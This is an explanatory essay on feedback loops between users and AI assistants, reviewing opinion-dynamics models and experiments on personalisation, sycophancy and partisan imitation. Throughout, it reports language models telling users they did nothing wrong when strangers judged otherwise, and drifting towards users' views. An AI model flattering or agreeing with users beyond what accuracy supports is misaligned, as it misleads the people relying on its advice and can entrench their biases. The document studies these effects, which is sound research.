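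"Outwards" here means away from the assistant's default character, whereas amplification in the strict sense means movement away from the average person. Put the average at 0 and the default character at +0.8, as before. An assistant with g = 1.5 moves the cautious man from +1.5 to +2.2, which is amplification. It moves a user who starts at +0.3 to −0.2, because he is less cautious than the assistant and it exaggerates that difference. He goes from slightly more cautious than average to slightly less. An exaggerating assistant therefore amplifies the traits of people at the extremes, but pushes people between the average and its own default towards the average or past it.

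### What the mathematics of news feeds adds

The equation belongs to an old family of opinion models. In the French–DeGroot model, which *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) describes as foundational, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of their neighbours' current opinions. If everybody keeps averaging and the network is well connected, everybody ends up agreeing. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each person also stays partly anchored to their starting view, so disagreement can last. The pull towards b in the loop model is an anchor of this kind.

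The published model closest to the loop model has a news feed in place of the assistant. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) models one reader with an opinion between −1 and +1 and a feed that offers articles. After each article, the reader's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their current opinion and the article's position. This is the loop model's equation with the article's position replacing the assistant's behaviour.

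In this model, every article is entirely for or entirely against, at +1 or −1, and readers click more often on articles that agree with them. The feed tracks clicks and mostly shows the side with the better click record, showing the other side 5% of the time. If a reader starts mildly in favour, at 0.3, and the original opinion and the articles have equal weight, the formula puts the reader's eventual opinion at about 0.6. A feed that chose articles by coin toss would have brought the same reader down to 0.15, because the articles for and against would average to zero.

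The feed therefore amplifies, even though nobody designed it to exaggerate, because every article it can offer is further from neutral than the reader, who starts at 0.3. Its average article, at 0.9, is three times as far from neutral as the reader at first, and one and a half times as far once the reader reaches 0.6. The reader settles there, at double the starting distance, as in the row for g = 1.5 above. The ratio of article to reader falls as the reader moves out because articles can't go beyond 1. A real assistant presumably has a ceiling too, since an answer about a mortgage can only sound so worried, and this is one reason not to take the runaway case literally.

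Rossi and colleagues also found that the same reader can end up on the other side, at about −0.3, if the early clicks happen to favour the opposing articles. Still, most of their simulated readers became more extreme, and extreme readers clicked more, so the operator gains clicks from the effect it causes. Making the feed more random reduces both the distortion and the clicks. For a reader who starts undecided, the formula gives a click rate of about 70% with the personalised feed and 50% with random articles.

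A survey of the whole readership could miss all of this. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) applies the same kind of equation to a population. In one case, the feed picks a random item for each user and shows it repeatedly. The items are distributed exactly as the users' opinions are, and the users have almost no anchor. Each user's opinion drifts to the position of their item. The typical (root-mean-square) change is about 1.4 standard deviations, yet the distribution of opinions looks the same as at the start.

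A chat assistant can write an answer at any position, including 0.3, so it lacks the feed's built-in reason to exaggerate. Researchers have begun to measure whether it exaggerates anyway.

### What the equation leaves out

The claim that an assistant which mirrors its user has no effect on them assumes that its picture of the user is up to date. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) drop that assumption in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a mathematical model of people's values. At each step, their assistant moves its picture a fraction of the way towards the user's current values and pulls the user towards that picture. If the user's values stay constant, the picture catches up and the pull disappears. If the user's circumstances keep changing, the picture is always out of date, and the pull keeps the user further behind those circumstances than they would otherwise be. Leaving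 out friends and random exploration, the equations imply that the assistant multiplies the user's lag by 1 + (pull ÷ learning rate), so the lag doubles when the assistant pulls as fast as it learns.

Suppose our cautious man has had a good year and is ready to take more risks, but the assistant still responds to him as he was last winter. It mirrors him accurately but late, which slows a change he might welcome. Stored memories and written profiles make this kind of lag plausible, since they can stay the same after the user's mood has changed. Tomašev and colleagues call the extreme form of this lag value lock-in. They also describe a "trust trap". In their model, people use an assistant more when its picture of them is a close match, so a user can happily keep using a well-matched assistant while both lose touch with the world around them.

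An assistant that mirrors its user may also do so with a constant error. If it always sounds slightly more worried than he does, by 0.1, and k = r, the user ends up 0.1 further out. If r is only a fifth of k, he ends up 0.5 further out, because little else in his life corrects the error. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect among 20 simulated speakers, whose opinions were numbers between 0 and 1 and averaged 0.50 at the start. A language model put the opinions into words and read the other speakers' words back into numbers, while a fixed rule updated the opinions. Very pliable speakers came to agree, as the theory predicts, but the opinion they settled on depended on the language model. It was 0.50 with GPT-5.4, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The models misstated or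 misread opinions in a consistent direction, and the pliable speakers accumulated the errors. Groups that included stubborn speakers stayed close to the levels that the theory predicted. Akbar and colleagues warn that the simulations don't predict how human opinions change, but the arithmetic holds for anybody with a weak anchor.

Certainty is missing from the equation altogether. The man's caution might stay at +1.5 while he becomes much surer that caution is right. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, built a loop for certainty, and it behaves differently. (Bayesian models of users who talk to agreeable chatbots can also spiral.) A user wavers between two interpretations of something. The user's own scepticism draws him or her back towards indecision, while feedback pushes towards whichever interpretation he or she currently favours. The strength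 of the feedback is a product:

feedback = how strongly the assistant echoes the user × how much the user likes flattery

If feedback is weaker than a threshold, the user returns to indecision. If it is stronger, the slightest lean decides which interpretation the user comes to favor. With the threshold at 1, feedback of 1.5 leaves the user about 84% sure of one interpretation, and feedback of 2 about 90% sure. The strength of the feedback is the assistant's sycophancy multiplied by the weight the user gives to flattery, so a user who discounts flattery entirely stays below the threshold even with the most sycophantic assistant. This is also theory without data, and the threshold assumes a user with no prior leaning. Still, unlike the loop model, it allows for a small difference at the start to send two similar people in opposite directions.

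The equation also leaves out the user's choice of topics. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes routines that the user and chatbot build together. The chatbot offers possibilities, the user picks some and reinforces them, and the range of possibilities gradually narrows. A man who asks only about dangers will get answers about dangers, even from an assistant that doesn't tend to exaggerate. In the equation, this would look like a rise in g, although his questions caused it.

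Finally, g may differ from trait to trait, since an assistant could exaggerate a user's caution while softening his bad temper. The traits also affect one another. If the man becomes more withdrawn, he sees fewer people, so r falls and the assistant can change all his other traits more easily.

### Faces, dots and financial managers

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024, Nature Human Behaviour) reports the best-known experiments on a loop between people and AI, with 1,401 participants in all. The experiments studied judgements, mostly with right and wrong answers, so the researchers could measure exactly how far people's answers shifted.

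In the main experiment, 50 people looked at sets of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. They gave this answer 57% of the time in the first block of trials and 52% afterwards, so people seem to correct themselves with practice.

The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements and showed it 300 new sets. It classified 65% of them as "more sad", so the bias had grown from 3 percentage points to 15. In the loop model, this is a mirroring ratio of about 5, with the group of participants in place of the user.

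The exaggeration came from noise in the human answers. If labels have nothing to do with the faces but 53% of them read "sad", a program can do no better than answer "sad" every time, which makes it right 53% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random labels with that slight bias towards "sad", it called every set sad. When they trained it on correct labels with 3% switched, its bias stayed at 3 points. The participants' judgements, which were right only 63% of the time, fell between these extremes. A network of this kind will therefore exaggerate a shared tendency most where people are least consistent.

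Another 50 people then worked alongside the network. They first judged 150 sets alone and showed no bias overall, answering "more sad" 49.9% of the time after an initial tilt had worn off. Then, on each of 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could change theirs. When the AI's answer differed, they switched about a third of the time. The answers they gave before seeing the AI's are more telling. Across the six blocks, 56.3% of these were "more sad", rising from 50.7% in the first block to 61.4% in the last, which was about three quarters of the way from their baseline to the AI's rate.

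No such amplification appeared when people took the AI's place. Participants who had studied other people's answers said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, about as often as the first group. People who then saw those participants' answers went from saying it 50.6% of the time to 51.5%, a difference that chance could explain, and switched only 11% of the time when the other person disagreed. Two further groups were misled about the source of the answers. In the last block, people who saw AI answers labeled as human said "more sad" 55.3% of the time, and people who saw human answers labeled as AI said it 54.6% of the time. Both the AI's answers and the belief that answers came from an AI therefore contributed, and neither alone had the full effect.

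The second task shows that the same kind of learning can also make people more accurate. Participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, and worked in turn with an accurate algorithm, a noisy one and one that overestimated by 25 points on average. After working with the biased algorithm, people overestimated by 2.7 points, up from 0.6 before. That is a small fraction of the algorithm's error, but a separate group who worked only with the biased algorithm, and for longer, overestimated by 5 points. With the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, and by more with longer practice. They had to answer before they saw the algorithm's estimate, so they weren't just copying it. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two effects were about the same size.

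For a more realistic test, the researchers asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, for pictures of financial managers. White men made up 85% of the results. Fifty people looked at these pictures, three at a time for a second and a half. Before and after, they chose which of six people of different races and sexes was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% after. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead chose him 28% of the time before and 27% after.

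### Whose bias grew?

These are careful experiments, and the explanation by noise is convincing because the researchers tested it directly. But they amplified a group's bias, not one person's trait. One group's answers trained the network, a different group later learned from it, and nobody retrained it on the second group's answers, so the loop ran only once. The second group had no bias to amplify when they first used the AI, but acquired one from it.

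The AI also gave every participant the same gloomy answers, so any influence on someone who tended to see happy faces would have weakened that tendency. This is the top row of the loop model, a pull towards a fixed default character. It looks like amplification because the default character happened to exaggerate what people in general already did.

This still matters for assistants that developers train on pooled user feedback. Users' judgements are noisy too, so a slight preference that users share, such as one for cautious advice, could become a marked feature of the assistant's default character. This may not happen in language models, which are much more complex than a network that sorts pictures of faces into two classes.

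Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the learned bias lasts. It might fade as quickly as the participants' own early bias, which faded after they had worked alone for a few dozen trials. Even a lasting habit of seeing sadness in faces would be quite different from a trait such as neuroticism.

### From feeds to conversations

A system must repeatedly detect and respond to a person's tendencies to amplify them. Social media feeds have done this for years. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that conversation lets a system do this more closely, and they break the process into steps.

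| Step | Social media feed | Conversation with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Clicks, follows, viewing time, reactions | Requests, corrections, confidences, return visits |
| Inferring | Likely interests | Goals, beliefs, personal circumstances |
| Adapting | Which posts appear and in what order | Framing, explanations, questions, advice |
| Influencing | Exposure, other people's reactions, visible norms | Reassurance, recommendations, replies to objections |
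| Updating | A new ranking and the user's next selection | New context or memories and the user's next request |

They call the closer connection between these steps feedback-loop tightening, and four features of assistants make it plausible. First, an assistant composes its own replies, so it can answer an objection the user has just raised. Second, its memory may preserve mistaken assumptions along with useful preferences. Third, it can use the meaning of what people write; a user may tell it exactly why a suggestion was unwelcome, whereas a feed records that someone scrolled past a post. Fourth, one assistant may help with work, shopping and a quarrel with a sister, so an inference from one part of life can affect advice about another.

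These features change different quantities in the loop model. Replies fitted to the latest objection would probably raise k, the assistant's pull. Better inference shortens the lag in the assistant's picture of the user, while stale memories lengthen it. An assistant that handles everything may replace people who used to handle some of it, and so lower r. None of the four by itself raises g above 1. Doubling k has the same effect on the resting point as halving r. Either change makes the partial mirror moderate more and the exaggerating one amplify more. A tighter loop therefore has a stronger effect, but whether it moderates or amplifies still depends on how the assistant uses what it knows about the user.

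Li and colleagues give an illustrative example of someone who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who read it alone would find nothing wrong. Over many sessions, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and supplies more of them. They also discuss social media research on reinforcing spirals, in which people's interests guide what they look at and what they look at changes their interests. These spirals do not always escalate, and other experiences can weaken them.

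They also say that tightening is a hypothesis about design and that they have not measured it. An early check, *Tailored to you* (2026), gives the hypothesis limited support. Researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people ask a language model for advice every day for five days. Some used a version without personalisation, some a version that drew on their earlier conversations, and some a version that drew on a survey they had filled in beforehand. Several of the changes came mainly from repeated use, whichever version people had. If adaptation were the main cause from the first day, the personalised versions should have produced clearly larger changes on those measures. But five days is less than one step of the loop model as set out here, and even four weeks of strong exaggeration moves a user only from 1.0 to 1.2 in that model.

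## How far assistants take on their users' traits, and whether users prefer it

In the loop model, an adaptive assistant moderates its user's traits if its mirroring ratio is below 1 and amplifies them if the ratio is above 1. To measure the ratio for caution, researchers would need to rate on the same scale how cautious the user is, how cautious the assistant is with that user, and how cautious the same assistant is with a stranger. Experiments so far have usually measured only one or two of these, so they can show that assistants move towards their users more easily than they can show how far.

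### Two weeks of real conversations

The most realistic test, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), used people's own chats. For two weeks, 38 students at 11 US colleges took their everyday chatbot questions to GPT 4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked 90 questions each on average, on topics including coursework, budgets, anime and stress. The researchers, from MIT and Penn State, then gave these histories to five models and asked them for advice on ten personal conflicts.

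The ten conflicts came from a Reddit forum where readers judge whether the poster behaved badly, and in every case they had decided that the poster was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. Another model judged the replies, and its judgments matched the majority of three human judges about four times in five. Each model answered under three conditions: with no history, with a student's full conversations, and with a stored profile compiled from those conversations.

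| Model | Sycophantic replies, no history | Change with full conversations | Change with stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no clear change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |

Agreement rose in every model except GPT 5.1, the newest of the five. In three of the other four, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. When given a profile, Gemini told users they had done nothing wrong in roughly three quarters of cases where a crowd of strangers thought otherwise. Agreement had less room to rise in GPT 4.1 Mini, which already excused most users. The Llama figures are less reliable, because the model produced gibberish with 38% of the students' histories, which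 the researchers had to leave out.

Most of this is probably not mirroring. Jain and colleagues also gave the models long stretches of machine-written chats that contained nothing about the student. Agreement rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. For the first two, that is close to the effect of the student's own conversations. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain adds that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. The stored profile also came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may account for much of its effect.

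Models that had guessed the student's personality more accurately did not clearly agree with the student any more or less. An assistant that took on its users' traits should be harder on a self-critical student than on a self-satisfied one. These models seem to have become more lenient with everybody, which is sycophancy without much mirroring. That could still amplify users' traits, because an assistant that approves of whatever its user did will approve of the cautious man's caution and a gambler's recklessness.

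The same study found better evidence of mirroring in politics. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Each student saw a version written with their history and one written without it, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each reflected their views. On average the history made no clear difference. But when a model had guessed a student's politics very accurately, its explanations moved a quarter to half a point towards the student's views, compared with when it had declined to guess.

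A model can mirror a user's traits only if it infers them correctly, and often it doesn't. MIT News reports that about half of the political guesses were accurate, but the two models differed. Students rated the guess at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases for Claude and 71% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Both models guessed personality better than politics, presumably because a question about a deadline or a flatmate reveals more about temperament than about views on tax policy. The students rated both the guesses and the explanations, so some of the correlation between the two ratings may come from students who rate everything generously.

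Similarity ratings also can't detect exaggeration. A moderately left-wing student would rate an explanation far to the left of her as less similar to her views, just as she would one too far to the right. The ratings show that assistants moved towards some users' opinions, but not whether any moved past them.

### A debate in which the model gave way

*Beyond One-Way Influence*, by Jiang, Guo and colleagues, measured both sides of a conversation on the same scale. The researchers recruited 266 Americans and assigned each of them one of 50 controversial topics. Some participants debated the topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was set up to argue against their view. Others debated with a personalised version that was also given their age, occupation, self-description and opinions. A control group read one opposing statement and could search the web.

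People's opinions changed little more with a chatbot than they did in the control group. On a five-point scale, they changed by 0.87 points with the standard chatbot, 0.93 with the personalised one and 0.75 in the control group, and chance could explain the differences. These figures count changes in either direction, so they include people who merely answered a little differently the second time. The model's own rating, collected after the debate, had shifted more, by 1.19 points in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalised one.

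The model and the participant started about 3.5 points apart. If all of the model's movement was towards the participant, the standard version covered about a third of that distance and the personalised version about two fifths. So on average, the model began as the participant's opponent and ended closer to neutral, but did not join the participant's side. The gap narrowed mainly because the model moved in 89 of the 166 debates, and mainly because the participant moved in 36.

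These fractions are consistent with partial mirroring, in which the assistant moves toward the user but does not fully match them. They are not mirroring ratios, because the model started from an opinion the researchers had assigned rather than from its default character. Most of the convergence came from the model, which a similarity score alone would not have shown.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation strengthened the movement on both sides, but the evidence is thin. The difference between the two chatbots is 0.29 points, and the published spreads imply a standard error of about 0.17, so it could easily be due to chance. Six people in the personalised group and one in the standard group moved so far that they swapped positions with the model, but these numbers are too small to be much evidence.

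What participants said may have mattered more than the information the model already had about them. Either side was most likely to shift position in exchanges where people told personal stories. If a cautious man mentions that his parents lost their house when interest rates rose, the assistant will probably defend variable-rate mortgages less strongly, although telling the story doesn't make it better evidence. Participants noticed that the model had moved closer to them but underestimated by how much. At least half rated it 5 or more out of 9 for being overly agreeable, even though its job was to disagree.

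### Imitators that overshoot

Neither of these experiments found an assistant that expressed a trait more strongly than its user did. The clearest evidence of such exaggeration comes from a different task, in which language models impersonate people.

*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested how six language models imitated 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 US presidential election. The models wrote replies in these people's names to posts the real people had answered. In one condition the model received only a number for the person's political leaning. In the other it received the person's usernames, biography and 30 of their posts, and had to work out the leaning. An automatic classifier labelled every human post and imitation as pro-Republican, pro-Democratic or neutral.

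Most models' imitations of users became more partisan when the models had more information. With only the number, DeepSeek's imitations of Republican-leaning users were pro-Republican about 45% of the time. With the posts, this rose to 95%. For users whom the researchers had classed as neutral, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13% when the model had read 30 of their posts.

A hypothetical example shows roughly what this means for the mirroring ratio, which is the imitator's partisanship score divided by the user's. Nudo and colleagues scored each post +1 if it was pro-Republican, −1 if it was pro-Democratic and 0 if it was neutral, then averaged the scores. Suppose half of a user's posts are pro-Republican and half are neutral, so the user scores +0.5. If 95% of the imitations are pro-Republican and the rest are neutral, the imitator scores +0.95, which makes it 1.9 times as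 partisan as the user. For a user whose posts are all pro-Republican, the same imitator has a ratio of 0.95, so it slightly understates that user's partisanship.

This calculation assumes that DeepSeek treated all Republican-leaning users alike, which the published averages can't confirm. But it shows that a single exaggerated stereotype would push mild partisans further from the centre and leave strong ones about where they are. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers who use language models, similarly warns that the models flatten differences within groups because they favour common patterns in their training data. The result would be to impose the same stereotype on everyone in a group rather than amplify each user's own traits.

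The exaggeration extended to style. Only about 13% of the human posts contained an emoji and 4% a hashtag, while the Mistral model used them in roughly half of its replies. The rainbow emoji was nearly 20 times as common in DeepSeek's imitations as in the human replies, and some campaign hashtags were 10 to 15 times as common. Most of the models also tended to write replies more toxic (rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away) than the typical post in the person's own sample of 30.

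The larger Gemini model was a partial exception because, when given the posts, it reproduced people's political leanings better than any other model. But Google's models wrote toxic replies more often than the humans did, so a model can imitate people fairly accurately in one respect and exaggerate in another. A single mirroring ratio for a whole assistant would not show this difference.

Nudo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training leads models to favour slogans and labels because such words are good predictors of the text around them. Another possible reason, also behind Glickman and Sharot's biased network, is that if 60% of someone's posts are partisan, a model that always writes the likeliest next post will write a partisan one every time.

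The choice of posts probably contributed too. All the samples came from a collection of election posts, so the models had no examples of what the same people wrote about other subjects. Someone who posts mostly about other things would look preoccupied with politics in such a sample. Nudo and colleagues acknowledge that a broader history might have produced different results.

Simulated people do not always become more extreme. *From Tokens To Agents* reports that models with safety and helpfulness training often drift towards consensus when they simulate social media discussions in which real users would keep quarrelling. Nudo and colleagues may have found caricatured partisans instead because they asked for a single reply in the voice of one person, whereas models in a simulated discussion answer one another repeatedly and can accommodate each other. Exaggeration may therefore depend on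 the task as well as on the model.

### Imitating a user and assisting one

The instructions in the X experiment presented a person's usernames, biography and tweets as the model's own and directed it to reply as that person. Unlike an imitator, which uses such information to decide what to sound like, an assistant normally speaks to the user and uses it to decide what would help.

Suppose a model has read 30 of the cautious man's messages. If it is imitating him, it might write "Never sign anything on the first day", even if he signs things on the first day about as often as most people, because a recognisable trait is the easiest way to make the text sound like him. If it is his assistant, it could use the same messages to predict that he will want to see the early-repayment charges first, and then explain calmly that they are small. The assistant could personalise every answer in this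 way without becoming cautious itself, so its mirroring ratio for caution could be close to zero.

For this reason, the figures from X should not be used directly in the loop model as the ratio for an assistant. But exaggeration could carry over from imitation to assistance in two ways. First, people ask assistants to write as them, in emails, complaints, dating profiles and posts. If the man's assistant drafts his letters to the bank in a more worried tone than he would have, and he signs them, he has acted more cautiously than usual, and the bank will treat him accordingly.

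The other way is through the assistant's idea of the user. If a model that reads someone's history forms an exaggerated idea of them, it may fit its advice to that idea even when it speaks in its own voice. A stored profile that began as "asked twice about fixed-rate mortgages" might become "highly risk-averse", and the assistant might then stop mentioning riskier options. The sharp rise in agreement that Jain and colleagues found with stored profiles is compatible with this, but they measured approval of the user and not the content of the profiles, so this explanation remains a guess.

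Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost. They could measure the caution of several hundred people, then have an assistant advise each of them on the same ten decisions, once with their history and once without it. Judges who don't know which advice drew on the history could rate how cautious it is, on the same scale used for the people. This would give all three positions in the mirroring ratio, separately for mild and extreme users. A second version could ask the assistant to write as the user, to see how much of the exaggeration comes from impersonation.

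### Do people like their own personality in an assistant?

Assistants might mirror users more in future if users turn out to like it. People tend to be drawn to others who resemble them, which psychologists call similarity-attraction, and companies could design products around this tendency.

*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, Communications Psychology, 2026) reports three experiments with 100 recruits each. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. Each chatted with two versions of a GPT-4 or GPT-4.1 model and rated both on six statements, including "I enjoyed our conversation" and "I felt that we are similar". The average of the six ratings was the affiliation score, a measure of how connected the person felt.

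In the first experiment, one version of the chatbot wrote like an anxious person and the other like a calm one. Overall, participants felt closer to the calm version. More anxious participants felt closer to the anxious version than less anxious participants did (a correlation of .30), but anxiety had no clear relationship with how close they felt to the calm one. The gap between the two versions was therefore smaller for more anxious participants, but this doesn't show that anxious people prefer an anxious chatbot.

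The participants' own messages show one step of the feedback loop between user and assistant. People wrote more negative messages to the anxious version than to the calm one, and the difference was larger for people who were more anxious to begin with. Mirroring the most anxious people's worry seems to have drawn out more of it. The chat lasted only ten minutes, so this is at most a change in their temporary state, not their personality.

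The second experiment compared an outgoing version with an introverted one. Extroverts felt closer to the outgoing version than introverts did (a correlation of .28), but introverts did not feel closer to the introverted version than extroverts did (.02). Castiello and colleagues suggest that it is hard to convey quietness or calm in a short conversation. A worried person can write about their worries, and an outgoing one can suggest going climbing, but a contented introvert who says little doesn't give the other person much to recognise.

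The third experiment is the most relevant, because it used each participant's whole personality profile. A hundred people filled in a Big Five questionnaire. One version of GPT-4.1 then received their exact scores, and another received the reverse, so a talkative, tidy person's second chatbot was quiet and messy. After 24 turns with each, 64% felt closer to the version with their own profile. The average difference in closeness was 0.57 SD, a medium-sized effect, and the researchers had preregistered the prediction.

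They had also predicted that the preference would grow with the distance between the two versions, and it did, though only just significantly (p = 0.045). If people with unusual personalities are the keenest on being mirrored, they are also the people whom an exaggerating assistant would amplify most. The formula for distance needs a closer look, however. It adds up the squared differences between a person's profile and its reverse across the five traits:

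distance = Σ (mᵢ − (−mᵢ))² = 4 Σ mᵢ²

Each mᵢ is the person's score on one trait, from −2 to +2, with 0 as the middle of the questionnaire's scale. Someone who scores 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 has a distance of 40. The result therefore concerns people far from the middle of the scale, who may not be far from the average. Most people describe themselves as fairly agreeable, so a typical person can score well above zero on agreeableness. The experiment supports the claim that people with pronounced profiles liked the mirror more, but only suggests that unusual people did.

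Participants may have preferred the mirror because it was nicer rather than because it resembled them. If most participants are agreeable, most of their reversed versions will be disagreeable, and few people enjoy that. The reversed versions did write many more negative messages than the mirrors. Agreeable participants also showed the strongest preference for the mirror, as one would expect if everyone liked the nicer chatbot. But as the distance grew, the reversed version should have become nastier, yet people liked it no less and liked the mirror more, which counts somewhat against this explanation. A better comparison would pair each person with somebody else's profile, matched for friendliness.

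The affiliation score is also a problem, because two of its six statements are directly about whether the chatbot seemed similar to or different from the participant. Somebody who noticed the resemblance but didn't care about it would still have scored higher. In the experiment on extraversion, the effect came mainly from these feelings of similarity and difference. The score still has some value, since the six answers are consistent with one another and agree closely with an established measure of connection. But it is safer to conclude that 64% felt closer to the mirroring chatbot than that 64% would choose it. OneReach.ai, whose software ran the chats, also funded part of the work, and one of the researchers advises the company.

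### Shared opinions count for more

A larger experiment varied personality and opinion separately. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a topic with a GPT-5 model for three to five minutes. The topics included space exploration, taxes on the rich and animal research. The researchers randomly assigned the model to be outgoing or introverted and to argue for or against the proposal. They had already measured each participant's extraversion and opinion, so they could compare people whose AI partner was similar to them with people whose partner was not.

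Participants rated a model that shared their opinion as more competent, trustworthy, warm and persuasive, and were more satisfied with the conversation. The correlations were modest, mostly between .14 and .29, but they appeared on every rating and for both sides of the argument.

Sharing a personality with the model had little or no effect on users' ratings, and any effect was the opposite of similarity-attraction. Introverts and extroverts rated the outgoing model about equally, but introverts rated the introverted model as less competent, trustworthy, warm and satisfying than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that two introverted partners may struggle to keep a conversation going, while an extrovert can carry it alone. They also consider that people may have come to see an outgoing manner as normal for assistants.

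Another possible reason is that the mirroring ratio was too high for mildly introverted participants. To check their instructions, the researchers gave the model the same personality questionnaire as the participants. On a scale from 1 to 5, the introverted model scored 1.27 on extraversion. A mildly introverted participant might score 2.5, half a point below the middle of the scale, while the model was 1.73 points below it, about three and a half times as far. Such a participant may have disliked the exaggeration more than the similarity. The outgoing model, at 5.00, was at least as extreme, but exaggerated cheerfulness is probably easier to put up with for five minutes than exaggerated reserve.

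This would partly reconcile the two studies. Castiello and colleagues' third experiment gave people chatbots with their own personality scores, and most liked the result. Eder and colleagues gave everyone a chatbot at one of two extremes and found no benefit from a match. But any reconciliation is tentative because the studies also differ greatly in other ways. The first used full profiles and friendly chat, while the second used a single trait and a debate. They overlap most on whether introverts prefer an introverted chatbot, and neither found that they do.

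Eder and colleagues also found that participants thought the model was more persuasive when it agreed with them, but changed their opinions more when it disagreed. The first finding is solid, but regression to the mean could produce some of the second. If a strong first answer softens by chance, the change counts as persuasion when the model disagreed with the participant and as a failure to persuade when it agreed. The study had no control group to show how much of the difference is real.

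The average effect doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned the model's side at random. Across all participants, opinions moved about 0.2 points towards the side the model argued. So the model persuaded people a little, and users' ratings are at best a poor guide to whether it did.

### What user ratings would reward

If users in general resemble the participants in these experiments, training assistants on user feedback should affect opinions and personality differently.

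People rate an assistant higher when it agrees with their opinions, but their opinions differ. No fixed view on taxes, for example, can please both those who want higher taxes on the rich and those who don't. To raise its ratings with both groups, an assistant has to find out what each user thinks and agree with it. Training on pooled ratings therefore encourages assistants to mirror users' opinions, even if nobody intended to personalise them. The correlations in the UK experiment were modest, but a developer with millions of ratings can detect a modest preference, and training will then shift the assistant towards it. Eder and colleagues point out that researchers don't yet know how much this has happened in current assistants.

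Extraversion is different because an outgoing manner seems to suit nearly everyone. If introverts and extroverts are equally happy with an outgoing assistant, ratings give the developer a reason to make it outgoing by default for everyone, and no reason to make it introverted for introverts. The same may be true of calmness, since participants in Castiello and colleagues' first experiment preferred the calm version overall. Ratings from users who have only used outgoing assistants may also reflect habit. If so, using each generation of products would lead people to prefer the next.

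A developer who tuned a separate assistant for each user might get a different result. Some very anxious people might rate an anxious assistant highest, and the 64% who felt closer to their own Big Five profile might prefer an assistant that adopted it. But a company that matched every assistant to its user would be wrong about the other 36%, who did not feel closer to their own profile. Participants also rated their partners after minutes, so the ratings can't show whether people would still like an assistant similar to themselves after six months.

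In the loop model, tuning on ratings would probably raise the mirroring ratio for opinions towards 1 and leave it low for extraversion. It would not obviously raise either ratio above 1, because an assistant that overshot a user's opinion would start to disagree with the user again. It could do so for users who enjoy hearing a stronger version of what they already think, but none of these experiments offered people that choice. An assistant tuned this way would agree with our cautious man about fixed-rate mortgages and with a gambler about cryptocurrency, and it would use the same cheerful tone with both.

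## What constant agreement does to a user's judgement

If an assistant agreed every day with a cautious man about mortgages and with a gambler about cryptocurrency, each might come to trust his own tendency more and correct it less. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured parts of this process, mostly over a single conversation. Their results differ, partly because some compared an agreeable chatbot with a critical one and others compared it with no chatbot.

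### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or praising a user beyond what accuracy or good advice supports. The theoretical paper *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that an assistant can endorse too readily: a factual claim, a judgement and a feeling. The cautious man might say that variable rates always rise, that his brother is a fool about money, or that he is right to be frightened of the new job. The paper also separates sycophancy from hallucination, in which a model makes things up. A reply can be sycophantic even if every sentence in it is true, because the assistant may have picked only the truths that suit the user.

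Warmth is a matter of tone, so an assistant can be warm without being sycophantic, as in "That sounds like an exhausting week, and I think you owe her an apology." But people may find warmth and sycophancy hard to tell apart. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for rating how sycophantic an assistant seems. One of its three facets, excitement, is associated with a good impression of the assistant, while another, obsequiousness, is not. The ratings are also linked to how empathetic the assistant seems.

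Sycophancy also differs from mirroring, because an assistant that mirrored a self-critical user would criticize them too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says "I think I did something wrong" and gets the sycophantic answer "You did what's right for you". The answer contradicts what the user said but approves of the user, and the paper calls this social sycophancy.

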